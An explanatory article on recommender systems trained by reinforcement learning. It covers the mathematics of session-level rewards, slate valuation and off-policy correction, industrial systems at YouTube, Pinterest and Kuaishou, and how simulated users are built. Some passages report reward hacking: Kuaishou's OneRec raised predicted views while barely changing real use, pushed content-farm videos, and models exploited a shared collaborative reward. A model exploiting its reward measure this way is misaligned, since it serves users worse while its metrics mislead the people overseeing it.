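# Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning: simulated users, social rewards and the risks of maximising engagement

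## Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

A recommender system is software that takes a catalogue too large for anyone to look through and picks a few items to show each person, such as the videos on YouTube's homepage or the films in a Netflix row. Among the older methods, collaborative filtering suggests what people with similar records liked, and content-based filtering compares descriptions of items with a profile of the user. Many large services now train neural networks to predict how a user will respond to each candidate item, and rank the candidates by that prediction.

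Some systems instead use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Afsar, Crump and Far (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems*, trace this approach to WebWatcher, a 1997 system that recommended web pages. They say it became practical only with deep reinforcement learning, which can handle large catalogues because it uses neural networks in the learning algorithm.

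The feed of the social network X is an example of conventional ranking. X published the code in January 2026, and according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the model predicts the probabilities of 15 things a user might do with a post and combines them in a weighted score. A ranker of this kind estimates the user's response to the current item, but not how recommending it affects everything the user does afterwards. For example, a user can click on a video and then close the app because of it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, a study from Google and YouTube, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) call such prediction myopic and wrote that practical recommenders largely worked this way.

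### A video session as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning treats a session on a video app as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of sequential choices under uncertainty. For example, a user opens the app and sees five thumbnails. She picks one, watches for six minutes and returns to the homepage, where the app shows her five more. She puts the phone down an hour later.

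The state, $s_t$, is the information the system has about the user when it makes a recommendation: her declared interests, the time of day, and above all which earlier recommendations she took or passed over and how long she watched. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and choice, so the state must include anything in her past that matters. In practice this is an approximation, since the logs leave out relevant events such as a bad day at work. Adding more history helps, but *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for recommendation within a session, notes that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of history the system takes in.

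The action, $a_t$, is the slate, the set of five videos on her screen. Ie and colleagues add an invisible sixth item that stands for "none of these", because she may ignore all five. A catalogue of 1,000 videos yields about 990 trillion ordered slates of five. No system can try them all, so the training algorithms need a way to learn without doing so.

The transition probability, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, is the chance that she moves from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ after seeing slate $a_t$. It covers her click, her growing boredom, her decision to quit, and any change in her tastes that the videos cause.

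After each slate the system receives a reward, $r_t$, a number that its designers define. It could be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, or the minutes she watched. The return adds up the rewards of the whole session, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

If she clicks on something in the first and third slates but ignores the second, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. With $\gamma = 0$ the return is 1, since only the first slate counts. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* that a discount factor near 1 makes the system weigh future rewards more heavily, while a factor of 0 makes it maximise only the immediate reward. The myopic recommender is therefore the special case in which $\gamma = 0$.

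The rule that turns states into slates is the policy, $\pi$. Training means looking for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

### Two videos and two horizons

In a simplified case, the app recommends one video at a time from a catalogue of two, A and B. When it shows a user A, she clicks with probability 0.6 and returns for another recommendation with probability 0.7. When it shows her B, she clicks with probability 0.4 and returns with probability 0.9. We assume these probabilities stay the same however often she sees each video, and we leave out discounting for now.

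If the app always shows A, its expected total clicks $V_A$ are 0.6 from this round plus another $V_A$ if she returns, which has probability 0.7. So $V_A = 0.6 + 0.7\,V_A$, which gives $V_A = 0.6/0.3 = 2$. The same reasoning for B gives $V_B = 0.4/0.1 = 4$. A myopic recommender picks A because 0.6 is more than 0.4, while a long-horizon recommender picks B because it yields twice as many expected clicks before she leaves for good.

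Showing B once in place of A gives up 0.2 of a click now and adds 0.2 to the chance of another round. This is worthwhile when the rest of the session is worth more than one click, which requires at least three rounds to remain, counting the current one. Discounting also favours A. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the expected totals for always showing A and always showing B become $0.6/(1-0.7\gamma)$ and $0.4/(1-0.9\gamma)$, and B's is higher only when $\gamma$ is above 10/13, or about 0.77. A system with $\gamma = 0.5$ therefore still picks A, even though it takes future rounds into account.

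Real catalogues contain items like these. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Cumulative User Engagement in Sequential Recommendation*, worked on a large shopping app, where recommendations keep coming until the user quits. They estimated two probabilities for each user and item: that the user clicks, $c$, and that the user quits, $q$. Quitting is an absorbing state, one that the user never leaves, and the expected number of clicks in a session of at most $T$ items is

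$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \prod_{i<t} (1 - q_i)$$

Each item's click probability is weighted by the probability that the earlier items have not driven the user away. The program computes the best sequence backwards from the last step, where it picks the item with the highest click probability because nothing comes after. This is planning with estimated probabilities and involves no trial and error, but it still optimises the long-horizon objective.

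Planning a sequence of recommendations matters because the items people click are not always the ones that keep them browsing. Zhao and colleagues found that the two rankings overlapped only partly. In their offline test with sequences of 20 items, planning produced 2.3 times the clicks of a greedy ranker, even though the share of viewed items that users clicked fell from 37% to 29%. The test favoured the planner, however, because it scored each sequence with the same probabilities that the planner had optimised. The live result is more reliable: over a week with equal traffic, planning produced about 7.6% more clicks than greedy ranking, and users browsed about 6% more items. Clicks per item viewed rose slightly in the live test, according to the published ratios, so the drop in the offline test may be partly an artefact of the model.

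### Whether coming back is good for her

A longer horizon helps the user only if returning is good for her, and this calculation doesn't take into account why she returns. Item B could be the first lesson of a guitar course or an episode that ends on a cliffhanger at one in the morning. In both cases the return probability is 0.9, so the long-horizon recommender will show the item.

Much of the technical literature assumes that the system's reward equals the user's utility. *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System* (2018) states this assumption unusually explicitly, and infers from it that a system maximising long-term reward satisfies the user in the long run. The inference is valid but depends entirely on the assumption.

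*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives a simple model of how the stipulation fails, in which the user consists of two decision-makers, one reflective and one impulsive. After each item, the reflective one still wants more with probability $q$, and otherwise gets nothing further out of the session. The impulsive one takes control of any given decision with probability $p$ and continues regardless. If, for example, $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$, the user gets something out of two videos on average, then watches about four more before she manages to stop. The log records a session of six videos, and a system that learns from it cannot distinguish the two she valued from the other four.

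Platforms may also want the habit for its own sake. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) describes a general shift towards judging recommendations over weeks or months, and gives as one example that social platforms may want to encourage habitual engagement. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) offers a more hopeful result, showing mathematically that a sufficiently patient platform can come close to the best possible engagement and the best possible user utility at once, without ever measuring utility. Besides being patient, the platform has to use a policy designed for this purpose, which places riskier items that a user might love alongside the popular ones.

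### Task, social and wellbeing rewards

If clicks and returns are poor evidence of what is good for the user, designers can change the reward. Three kinds recur in the research. The task reward is for the system's nominal job, such as an accepted recommendation, and in commercial feeds it is usually engagement: clicks, watch time, return visits. The social reward is for the quality of the relationship between user and system, and it belongs mainly to systems that converse. The wellbeing reward is for how the user fares, by her own considered judgement or by some measure of health or mood. In the plainest arrangement all of them enter the formula at the same place, inside $r_t$, with weights that the designers choose:

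$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \lambda_s \, r_t^{\text{social}} + \lambda_w \, r_t^{\text{wellbeing}}$$

The return then adds these sums up over the session exactly as before.

The split between task and social rewards comes from work on conversational agents. Pecune et al. (2020), in *A framework to co-optimize task and social dialogue policies using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to complete a task while building rapport, the sense between two speakers that they get along. They derived the social reward from conversations they had annotated for rapport. Galland, Pelachaud and Pecune (2022), in *Adapting conversational strategies in information-giving human-agent interaction*, used a single reward function that rewards the agent both for giving information and for keeping the user engaged. "Engaged" there refers to a person's non-verbal behaviour and turn-taking in conversation,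 not to clicks on a feed. Rewards for wellbeing are rarer. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) observes that most recommenders trained by reinforcement learning reward clicks, dwell time or views, and often neglect satisfaction and emotional stability.

A wellbeing term can reverse the choice between A and B. Suppose B is the cliffhanger and the designers subtract an amount $c$ for lost sleep each time the app shows it. B's total becomes $(0.4 - c)/0.1$, or $4 - 10c$, which is below A's total of 2 once $c$ exceeds 0.2. A small $c$ is enough because it is subtracted at every showing and adds up to $10c$ after discounting. A click arrives within seconds, but evidence about wellbeing might come from a survey weeks later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives fifty slates later is multiplied by about 0.005, so a wellbeing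 reward can be in the formula and barely affect the policy.

Return visits can be modelled as part of the transition or as part of the reward. In the example of A and B, returning is part of the transition and has value only because it leads to more clicks. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, a study from Pinterest, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) write it into the ideal reward, which is 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set period and 0 if not. They do not optimise this reward directly, because returns are rare and late, it is hard to tell which recommendation caused them, and full reinforcement learning is difficult to run at that scale. Instead, they reward earlier behaviour that predicts a return, such as saving a post or exploring related ones in depth. Netflix's ranking model, described in *GenRec* (2026),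 is likewise trained with more weight on the kinds of viewing that tend to precede long-term use. Its developers chose this approach over full reinforcement learning because it was simpler, more stable and cheaper. Long horizons are thus more widespread in industry than reinforcement learning is. Both systems still use continued engagement as evidence of long-term value, which makes it a task reward in the terms above.

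### Why simulated users stand in for real ones

A recommender that learns by trial and error has to explore, and *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that exploration naturally involves bad recommendations. To find out whether people return after seeing item B, for example, the system must show B to people, including those for whom it is a bad choice. The problem is worst early in training, and *Toward Simulating Environments in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendations* (2019) warns that live tests often give users a poor experience while the new algorithm is still badly trained.

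Live learning is also slow, because small differences in return probability matter a great deal and are hard to detect. If B's return probability were 0.91 instead of 0.90, its expected clicks would rise from 4 to 4.4. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power) takes around 13,500 users in each group, even for a single comparison involving one item and users who are all alike.

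Developers can use old logs instead, but these contain responses only to what an earlier policy showed. If that policy always showed A, the log contains no evidence about B. A user simulator is appealing because it is a program that stands in for people and can respond to whatever the recommender tries. Afsar and colleagues sort training and testing environments into static datasets, simulations and live users, and call live users the best and most expensive option. Developers typically use simulators to train a policy, or to weed out poor ones, before real people encounter it. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes how Google's researchers did this for YouTube Music. They built simulated new users from logged sign-up sessions and later listening, then used them to compare ways of asking new users about their tastes. *More Than a Score* (2026) also gives avoiding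 costly online interaction as the reason for using simulators.

However, a policy trained on a simulator also learns the simulator's errors. If the simulator sets B's return probability at 0.9, the recommender will learn to show B. If real people return with probability 0.75, B yields only 1.6 clicks, and A would have been the better choice.

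## How the recommendation policy is trained

Training on the behaviour of real people avoids a simulator's errors, but the algorithm must still choose between an enormous number of possible slates and learn from logs that reflect an older policy's choices. Researchers at Google published a method for each problem in 2018 and 2019, and tested both on YouTube.

YouTube recommends in two stages, as many large services do. Candidate generators pick a few hundred videos out of roughly a hundred million, and a ranker then scores them and orders them on the page. Ie and colleagues changed the ranker so that it could estimate the value of whole slates. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) changed one of the candidate generators so that it could learn from other recommenders' logs.

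### Valuing a slate one item at a time

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a Q-function, $Q(s, A)$, which is the expected return from showing slate $A$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Even the largest log covers almost none of the possible slates, so SlateQ, the method of Ie and colleagues, estimates a value for each video and calculates the slate's value from these.

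This requires two assumptions. The user picks at most one item from each slate, where "none of these" counts as an item. And the reward and the user's next state depend only on the item she picked, not on those she passed over. It follows that

$$Q(s, A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s, A)\, \bar{Q}(s, i)$$

where $P(i \mid s, A)$ is the probability that she picks item $i$ from this slate and $\bar{Q}(s, i)$ is the expected return once she has picked it. A common model of choice gives every item a weight for its appeal, and sets the probability of picking it to its weight divided by the total weight of everything on offer, including "none".

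For example, a slate might contain a prank clip with weight 2 and a documentary with weight 1. If the return is measured in minutes of watching, the clip is worth 10 when the user picks it and the documentary is worth 30. "None" has weight 1 and is worth 0, because the user leaves. The user picks the clip with probability 0.5 and the documentary with probability 0.25, so the slate is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 12.5 minutes. Suppose a dull trailer with weight 0.5, also worth 10 minutes, replaces the clip. The probabilities become 0.4 for the documentary and 0.2 for the trailer, and the slate is worth 14 minutes. The second slate is worth more because the trailer draws fewer clicks away from the documentary than the clip did.

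Ie and colleagues show that solving a linear program finds the best slate exactly. For the live test they used a faster rule, which multiplies each item's weight by its value and takes the items with the highest products. In the example, the products are 30 for the documentary, 20 for the clip and 5 for the trailer, so the rule picks the worse slate. The rule has no performance guarantee, though it did well in their simulations.

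The item values come from temporal-difference learning. Each time a user picks item $i$, the algorithm moves its estimate of $\bar{Q}(s, i)$ a little towards

$$r + \gamma \sum_{j \in A'} P(j \mid s', A')\, \bar{Q}(s', j)$$

which is the reward she has just produced plus the discounted estimate for the next slate, $A'$. The algorithm doesn't have to wait for the session to end, because its current estimate stands in for the rest. Over many sessions, the value of a later video passes back step by step to the videos that led to it. In one simulation, a rival method that learned a separate value for each of 1,140 slates took about six times as long to train.

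SlateQ's assumption that only the chosen item matters is doubtful. Ie and colleagues concede that thumbnails may make people curious even if nobody clicks them. If a user scrolls past a page of alarming headlines without opening any, SlateQ treats this as choosing "none" and leaves out any effect the headlines had.

More recent methods narrow the choice in other ways. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) use a language model to choose categories of content and a policy trained by reinforcement learning to choose items within them. They tested the method only on simulated users. The larger change has been the move to models that generate items instead of scoring them one by one, which we discuss below.

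### Learning from an older policy's log

Chen and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm that directly adjusts the policy's probability of recommending each item. After each recommendation, it raises the probability of the recommended item in proportion to the return that followed. The algorithm assumes that the policy being trained chose the items in the data, but YouTube's logs contained choices made by earlier versions of the policy and by different recommenders.

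In a toy simulation with ten items, item $i$ earns a reward of $i$, so the best policy always shows item 10. The old policy favoured the worst items, showing item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Uncorrected REINFORCE ends up showing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its frequency in the log. That gives item 10 a probability of only about 4.5%, while items 5 and 6 get about 13.6% each.

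The remedy is an importance weight. If $\beta$ is the old policy and $\pi$ the new one, each logged recommendation counts

$$\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

times. If the old policy showed a video with probability 0.01 and the new one would show it with probability 0.05, for example, a logged click on it counts five times. With this weight, the policy in the toy simulation learns to show item 10. On YouTube nobody had recorded $\beta$, so Chen and colleagues trained a second output of the same neural network to estimate it from the logged choices.

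The exact correction for a whole session multiplies the ratios of successive recommendations. If the ratio is 2 for each of ten recommendations, the product is 1,024, so a few unusual sessions would dominate training. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the ratio for the current recommendation, which introduces some bias, and capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, time spent watching fell by 0.52%.

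Importance weighting can't recover responses to videos that the old policy never showed. To collect some of these responses, Chen and colleagues gave 5% of users recommendations sampled from the policy's probabilities, instead of always its top choices. A model trained on the more varied data raised watch time by 0.07%.

The weighted policy also has a flaw of its own: it learns to recommend one video, while YouTube shows many. In a second simulation, two items earned 10 and 9 and the other eight earned 1. The policy put nearly all its probability on the best item and lost sight of the runner-up. Chen and colleagues corrected this by asking how likely an item is to appear at all in $K$ independent draws, which is $1 - (1 - \pi)^K$. The derivative of that expression with respect to $\pi$ is an additional multiplier on each update:

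$$K(1 - \pi)^{K-1}$$

With $K = 16$, as in the paper, the multiplier is about 13.8 for an item with probability 1% and 0.56 for one with probability 20%. The 20% item already appears in 97% of slates, so raising its probability further achieves little. Training therefore raises the probability of good but rare items quickly, then stops, which leaves room for other items.

In live tests, importance weighting nearly tripled the share of nominations that came from outside the most frequently nominated videos. Watch time didn't change significantly, but the number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%. Chen and colleagues infer from this that people enjoyed themselves more. The figures also allow a less favourable interpretation, since watching more videos in the same time means spending less time on each. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the gains from the series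 of experiments can't be summed, because each improvement became the baseline for the next.

Google's researchers later added models of user response and a separate network that estimates returns, in work from 2021 and 2022 cited in *Δ-OPE* (2024). Chen and colleagues had cut the product of ratios to a single factor, but Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues kept several in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026). On logs of music listening, their policy had a higher estimated reward per session with several factors than with one. These estimates rely partly on a model of how listeners would have responded, and there was no live test.

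### Crediting a return visit to a recommendation

When a user watches forty videos on Monday and comes back on Thursday, it is hard to tell which videos brought them back. Temporal-difference learning treats Thursday's visit as the next state after Monday's. The live version of SlateQ discounted the later reward by elapsed time, multiplying it by $\gamma^{\Delta/c}$, where $\Delta$ is the time between visits and $c$ sets the time scale. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c$ equal to one day, a reward three days later counts for 73% of its value.

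This works only if the system can match each visit with the next one. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with about 400 million daily users, had difficulty doing so when it tried to reward users' returns to the same creator over months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, found that the stored histories were so short that the system could link only 47% of consecutive encounters between a user and a creator. It also couldn't use a first encounter for training until a second had occurred.

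Li and colleagues used a predictor that estimates the state at the next encounter from the current one, so every encounter can be used for training immediately. Four networks estimate future clicks, substantial views, follows and gifts. The policy outputs a number that scales the creator's score in the ranking. Gifts occur in about 0.01% of examples, compared with 3% for clicks, so Li and colleagues trained the networks together, which lets data on common actions improve the estimates for rare ones.

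Errors in the predicted state cause errors in the estimated value. Li and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated value is at most $L\epsilon/(1 - \gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the predicted state and $L$ measures how sharply the reward can change with the state. This bound is $100L\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $10{,}000L\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the guarantee is weakest for long horizons, which the method was meant to handle.

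Pinterest avoids predicting distant states by rewarding earlier behaviour. To find out which behaviour to reward, Wang and colleagues studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to be active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. Clicking on many pins (Pinterest's posts) seemed to be a good sign that someone would become more active, but it was a bad sign once the researchers adjusted for how many pins each person had seen. Saving pins and exploring trails of related pins were good signs with or without the adjustment. Their model had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a day's behaviour predicts later return only modestly.

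Wang and colleagues then credit each pin with what the user does later in the session:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{i-1} r_i$$

Suppose a user opens a pin, saves another two steps later and downloads a third four steps later. If the save and the download are each worth 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the first pin's reward is 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629. The ranker learns to predict such rewards by ordinary supervised learning and adds the weighted predictions to its score. Engineers tune the weights to keep immediate engagement level. The method credits a pin with whatever follows it, including saves the user would have made anyway, so the evidence for the method comes from live tests rather than from the formula.

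In one of those tests, Pinterest penalised pins that people opened and left within a second without doing anything useful afterwards. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but over a longer period less active users engaged less and returned less often. For those users, the threshold separating a glance from real interest turned out to be nearer half a second. When Pinterest set a separate threshold for each group, the trend in return visits was positive for both.

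Pinterest also rewards engagement with pins that are unlike any of the user's established interests, by doubling the weight of those examples in training.

### Recommenders that write out item codes

A language model produces a sentence by choosing one word at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Generative recommenders do the same with items. OneRec, Kuaishou's system, gives each video a sequence of three codes that runs from coarse to fine. The first might cover cooking videos, the second noodle dishes, and the third a small group within those. With 8,192 possible codes at each position, three choices can single out any of about 550 billion combinations. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) writes the probability of an item as the product of the probabilities of its codes:

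$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{M} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the user's history and $M$ is the number of codes. The model doesn't need to score the whole catalogue, and a single network can replace both the candidate generators and the ranker.

Engineers first train such a model to predict the next video in the logs, which at best teaches it to imitate the recommender that produced them. They then apply reinforcement learning. The first version of OneRec (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *OneRec*) used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. This version increased watch time on Kuaishou by 1.6%. According to *ReAlign* (2026), the shopping search system OneSearch and the advertising system GR4AD use variants of the same technique.

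Kuaishou then changed methods. In the version that the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes, the model generates 512 videos for each of a random 1% of users. A separate network, the reward model, gives every video a score that it has learned from clicks, likes, viewing and other responses. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

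If three videos score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, their advantages are about −0.93, −0.46 and +1.39. The model makes the third more likely and the other two less likely. The size of each change depends on the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities, the same ratio as in Chen and colleagues' importance weight. A cap again keeps the ratio from growing too large.

The score is based on one user's predicted response to one video, and its formula contains no later rewards. In this respect OneRec is myopic, even though it uses reinforcement learning. Matveev and colleagues likewise criticise such systems for learning to agree with the ranking model rather than to maximise long-term reward. Wang and colleagues consider retention hard to optimise in a generative system.

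A policy that trains against a predictor will also exploit the predictor's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. At Kuaishou, training on videos generated by the latest policy, rather than by the original model, raised the predicted chance of viewing by 5.6% but the actual time people spent in the app by only 0.04%. Kuaishou attributes the difference to "slight reward hacking". Reinforcement learning also pushed the share of code sequences that matched a real video below 50%. An extra reward for valid codes raised it to 95%.

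Another side effect was that OneRec, without a separate filter, showed users considerably more videos from content farms, accounts that churn out clipped and recycled material. Kuaishou responded by reducing the reward for these videos whenever their share exceeded a target.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) cites reward hacking as one reason for adding real users' responses to training. OneRec-V2 also adjusts the reward for video length, because raw watch time favours long videos whether or not people like them. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) lists other members of the family for shopping (OneMall) and live streaming (OneLive).

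Many academic experiments are stricter and reward the model only when it generates the exact item the user chose next. Zhu, Di and colleagues (2026), in *From Interests to Semantic IDs*, point out that when every sampled item misses, the rewards are all equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Their model also writes search queries that describe the user's possible interests, and is rewarded if any query retrieves the right item. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* gives the model hints during training when it would be unlikely to find the target without them.

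Other work from November 2026 suggests that the policy can improve on its reward while losing variety. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) finds that models exploit the part of the reward that is the same for every user. In all six comparisons, a model trained with a reward based on collaborative filtering ranked fewer different products first, across all users, than one trained with a random reward. In the most extreme case, the numbers were 168 and 459. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improves the order of the top few items but makes the model worse at supplying the several hundred candidates that a separate ranker needs.

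### Gains in live tests

The table gives the main results from live tests of these systems. Where a slash separates two figures, the second is for Kuaishou Lite, a slimmer version of the app. A "successful session" on Pinterest is one with at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search.

| System tested | Compared with | Engagement | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlateQ on YouTube | Myopic ranker | More engagement time per session | None reported |
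| Top-K correction on YouTube | Importance weighting alone | Watch time +0.85%, videos viewed −0.16% | None reported |
| Pinterest, reward for later downloads and screenshots | Ranker without it | Successful sessions +0.36%, weekly active users +0.1% | None reported |
| Pinterest, penalty for quickly abandoned pins | Ranker without it | Successful sessions +0.16%, total time +0.35% | Fewer hides and reports |
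| Pinterest, reward for new interests | Ranker without it | Successful sessions +0.1%, saves +0.42% | Share of weekly users with two or more kinds of use +0.18% |
| OneRec, with the reward model choosing among its outputs | Earlier multi-stage system | Time in app +0.54% / +1.24%, seven-day retention measure +0.05% / +0.08% | None reported |
| OneRec, penalty for content farms | OneRec without it | Watch time and time in app stable | Exposure to farmed content −9.59% |
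| OneRec-V2 | First full OneRec | Time in app +0.467% / +0.741% | None reported |

At this scale, Kuaishou treats even a 0.1% change in time spent as significant. For someone who spends an hour a day in the app, 0.54% is about 19 seconds a day.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of OneRec's gain. On its own, the trained model roughly matched the old system on time spent, and its recommendations received 2% to 3% fewer likes and follows. The improvement came when Kuaishou had the model suggest many videos and used the reward model to choose among them. Separately, Kuaishou found that using the reward model's score in reinforcement learning raised time in the app by a little over 0.2%.

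The choice of engagement measure also matters. When Kuaishou rewarded its policy only for the predicted probability that a user would view a video, time in the app rose, but under most settings people watched fewer videos than they did without reinforcement learning. With the broader score, both time in the app and the number of videos watched rose.

Three of the tests measure something other than the amount of use. The number of users with several kinds of interest measures breadth, though it still counts engagement. Exposure to content farms measures the quality of what people see, as the platform judges it. Hides and reports come closest to measuring users' own judgement, because users have to object to a video to hide or report it, but most people who regret an hour of scrolling don't report a video because of it.

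## Simulated users built from choice models and interaction logs

A user simulator has to produce everything about a user that a recommender can observe, including what she clicks, when she leaves and whether she comes back. Developers can write the rules for this behaviour by hand or fit them to logs of real use, and many do both. *KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator of Kuaishou's short-video app that learns from logs how users respond to videos, but relies on hand-written assumptions about the effect of good recommendations on when users leave and whether they return.

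### From hidden tastes to a click

A simulated user has a hidden state, which the recommender has to infer from her behaviour. RecSim, an open-source platform that Ie, Hsu and colleagues presented in *RECSIM* (2019), can represent this state as a list of numbers between −1 and 1, one for her interest in each topic. Each item has a matching list of how much it concerns each topic. Multiplying the two lists topic by topic and adding up the results gives the user's interest in the item. If her interest is 0.8 in music and −0.5 in sport, a video that is half music and half sport scores 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. Items also have a quality that she discovers only by watching, so a dull video can still attract clicks.

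A choice model turns scores into click probabilities. The multinomial logit, a standard one, follows the rule from the SlateQ example and uses an exponential of each item's score as its weight. The probability that she picks item $i$ from slate $A$ is then

$$P(i \mid A) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{e^{v_0} + \sum_{j \in A} e^{v_j}}$$

where $v_i$ is the item's score and $v_0$ is the score of picking nothing. Suppose three videos score 2, 1 and 0, and picking nothing also scores 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. She therefore picks the top video with probability 0.61, the next with 0.22, and the last with 0.08, and ignores all three with probability 0.08.

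*Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System* derives the formula by assuming that the user always picks the video with the highest score after random noise has slightly changed each score. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the noise, and raises the top video's probability to 0.85. Halving the scores lowers it to 0.43.

The formula handles similar items badly. If the app adds a second copy of the top video to the slate, the two copies together get 76% of the picks and the runner-up drops from 22% to 14%, although a real viewer has little reason to want a video more because it appears twice. KuaiSim predicts each type of response to each video separately, such as a click, like, comment, follow or press of a "hate" button, and lowers the probabilities when the videos in a slate resemble each other.

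The network that makes these predictions takes the user's profile and recent history as input. Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained it on 1.4 million interactions between about 27,000 Kuaishou users and 7,551 videos. Kuaishou had shown people randomly chosen videos, so an older policy's choices did not skew the data.

### Patience, departure and return

After each slate, KuaiSim adds the videos and the user's responses to her history, so that they influence her next response. It also updates her "temper", a stock of patience that starts at the maximum length of a session. Poor recommendations use it up faster than good ones, and she leaves when it falls to a threshold. (The published pseudocode subtracts the reward from her temper, which taken literally would make good videos drive her away, but the accompanying explanation describes the opposite.)

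For example, suppose her temper starts at 10, each slate lowers it by 2 minus the slate's reward, and she leaves when it reaches 0. She stays for ten slates if each has a reward of 1, but leaves after seven if each has a reward of 0.5. RecSim can produce a similar effect with a time budget. Each video uses up its length minus a bonus for appeal, so an hour's budget covers ten six-minute videos with no bonus, or fifteen if each has a two-minute bonus.

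Once she has left, KuaiSim draws the day of her return from a geometric distribution:

$$P(\text{return on day } d) = (1 - p)^{d-1} p$$

A simulated user whose daily probability of returning, $p$, is 0.6 comes back after one day with probability 0.6, after two days with probability 0.24 and after three with probability 0.096. The average wait is $1/p$, or 1.67 days. In the model, $p$ is the sum of a term for the individual, a term for how much she liked the recommendations and a term common to everyone. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tuned the common term so that return times matched the logs, but the model assumes that good recommendations bring people back. When they trained policies to shorten the wait, the best averaged 3.48 days and the worst 3.57. This difference of about two hours measures how well each algorithm exploited the assumed effect and is not evidence that the effect exists.

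KuaiSim's rule returns every simulated user within ten days, so no user ever quits for good. Zhao, Liu and colleagues justify the limit on the grounds that almost all returns in the logs happened within that time, but this count excludes users who never came back.

Under both leaving rules, a user stays longer only if she likes what she sees. Neither rule allows for a user who stays because she can't stop, like the impulsive viewer described earlier.

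### What hand-written users are for

Designers can also build a gap between engagement and satisfaction into a simulator's rules. Ie, Hsu and colleagues describe an experiment in RecSim whose items range from "chocolate" to "kale". Chocolate produces a lot of immediate engagement, while kale produces less but tends to raise the user's satisfaction, which changes slowly and is tracked separately. The experiment tests whether an algorithm can learn from such a slow, noisy effect, but it doesn't measure how much of the content in a real feed is like chocolate.

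Ie, Hsu and colleagues built RecSim to find out under what conditions an algorithm works, and say they do not expect anyone to deploy a policy trained in it. In one experiment, they compared a greedy recommender, which knew the average user's tastes, with one that explored each user's tastes by trial and error. Exploring raised the click rate from 17.6% to 25.2% when users cared much more about topic than quality, but made almost no difference when topic mattered less (9.6% against 9.8%).

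*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) defends simple simulated users on similar grounds. It argues that modelling people realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, but that a few deliberately extreme users can show how a recommender behaves at its limits.

*SARDINE* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2024), a simulator from Naver Labs Europe and academic partners, shows how much the results depend on the rules for simulated users. It multiplies an item's attractiveness by the probability that the user looks that far down the slate, which falls by 15% with each position. Users also get bored. In the version with one recommendation at a time, a user who clicks on the same topic about five times in a row ignores everything for the next five steps.

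In Deffayet and colleagues' simulator, a greedy recommender that knows the user's tastes exactly gets a click on all 100 recommendations in a session if users don't get bored. When users can get bored and their interests drift slowly, it gets about 50, because every five clicks are followed by five steps without any. A policy trained by reinforcement learning gets close to 70 by varying the topics. But the simulator includes boredom so that short-sighted strategies will do badly, so this result doesn't show whether repetition puts real users off this much. REINFORCE, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind YouTube's candidate generator, did worse than the greedy recommender in the same test.

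### Training one network to catch another

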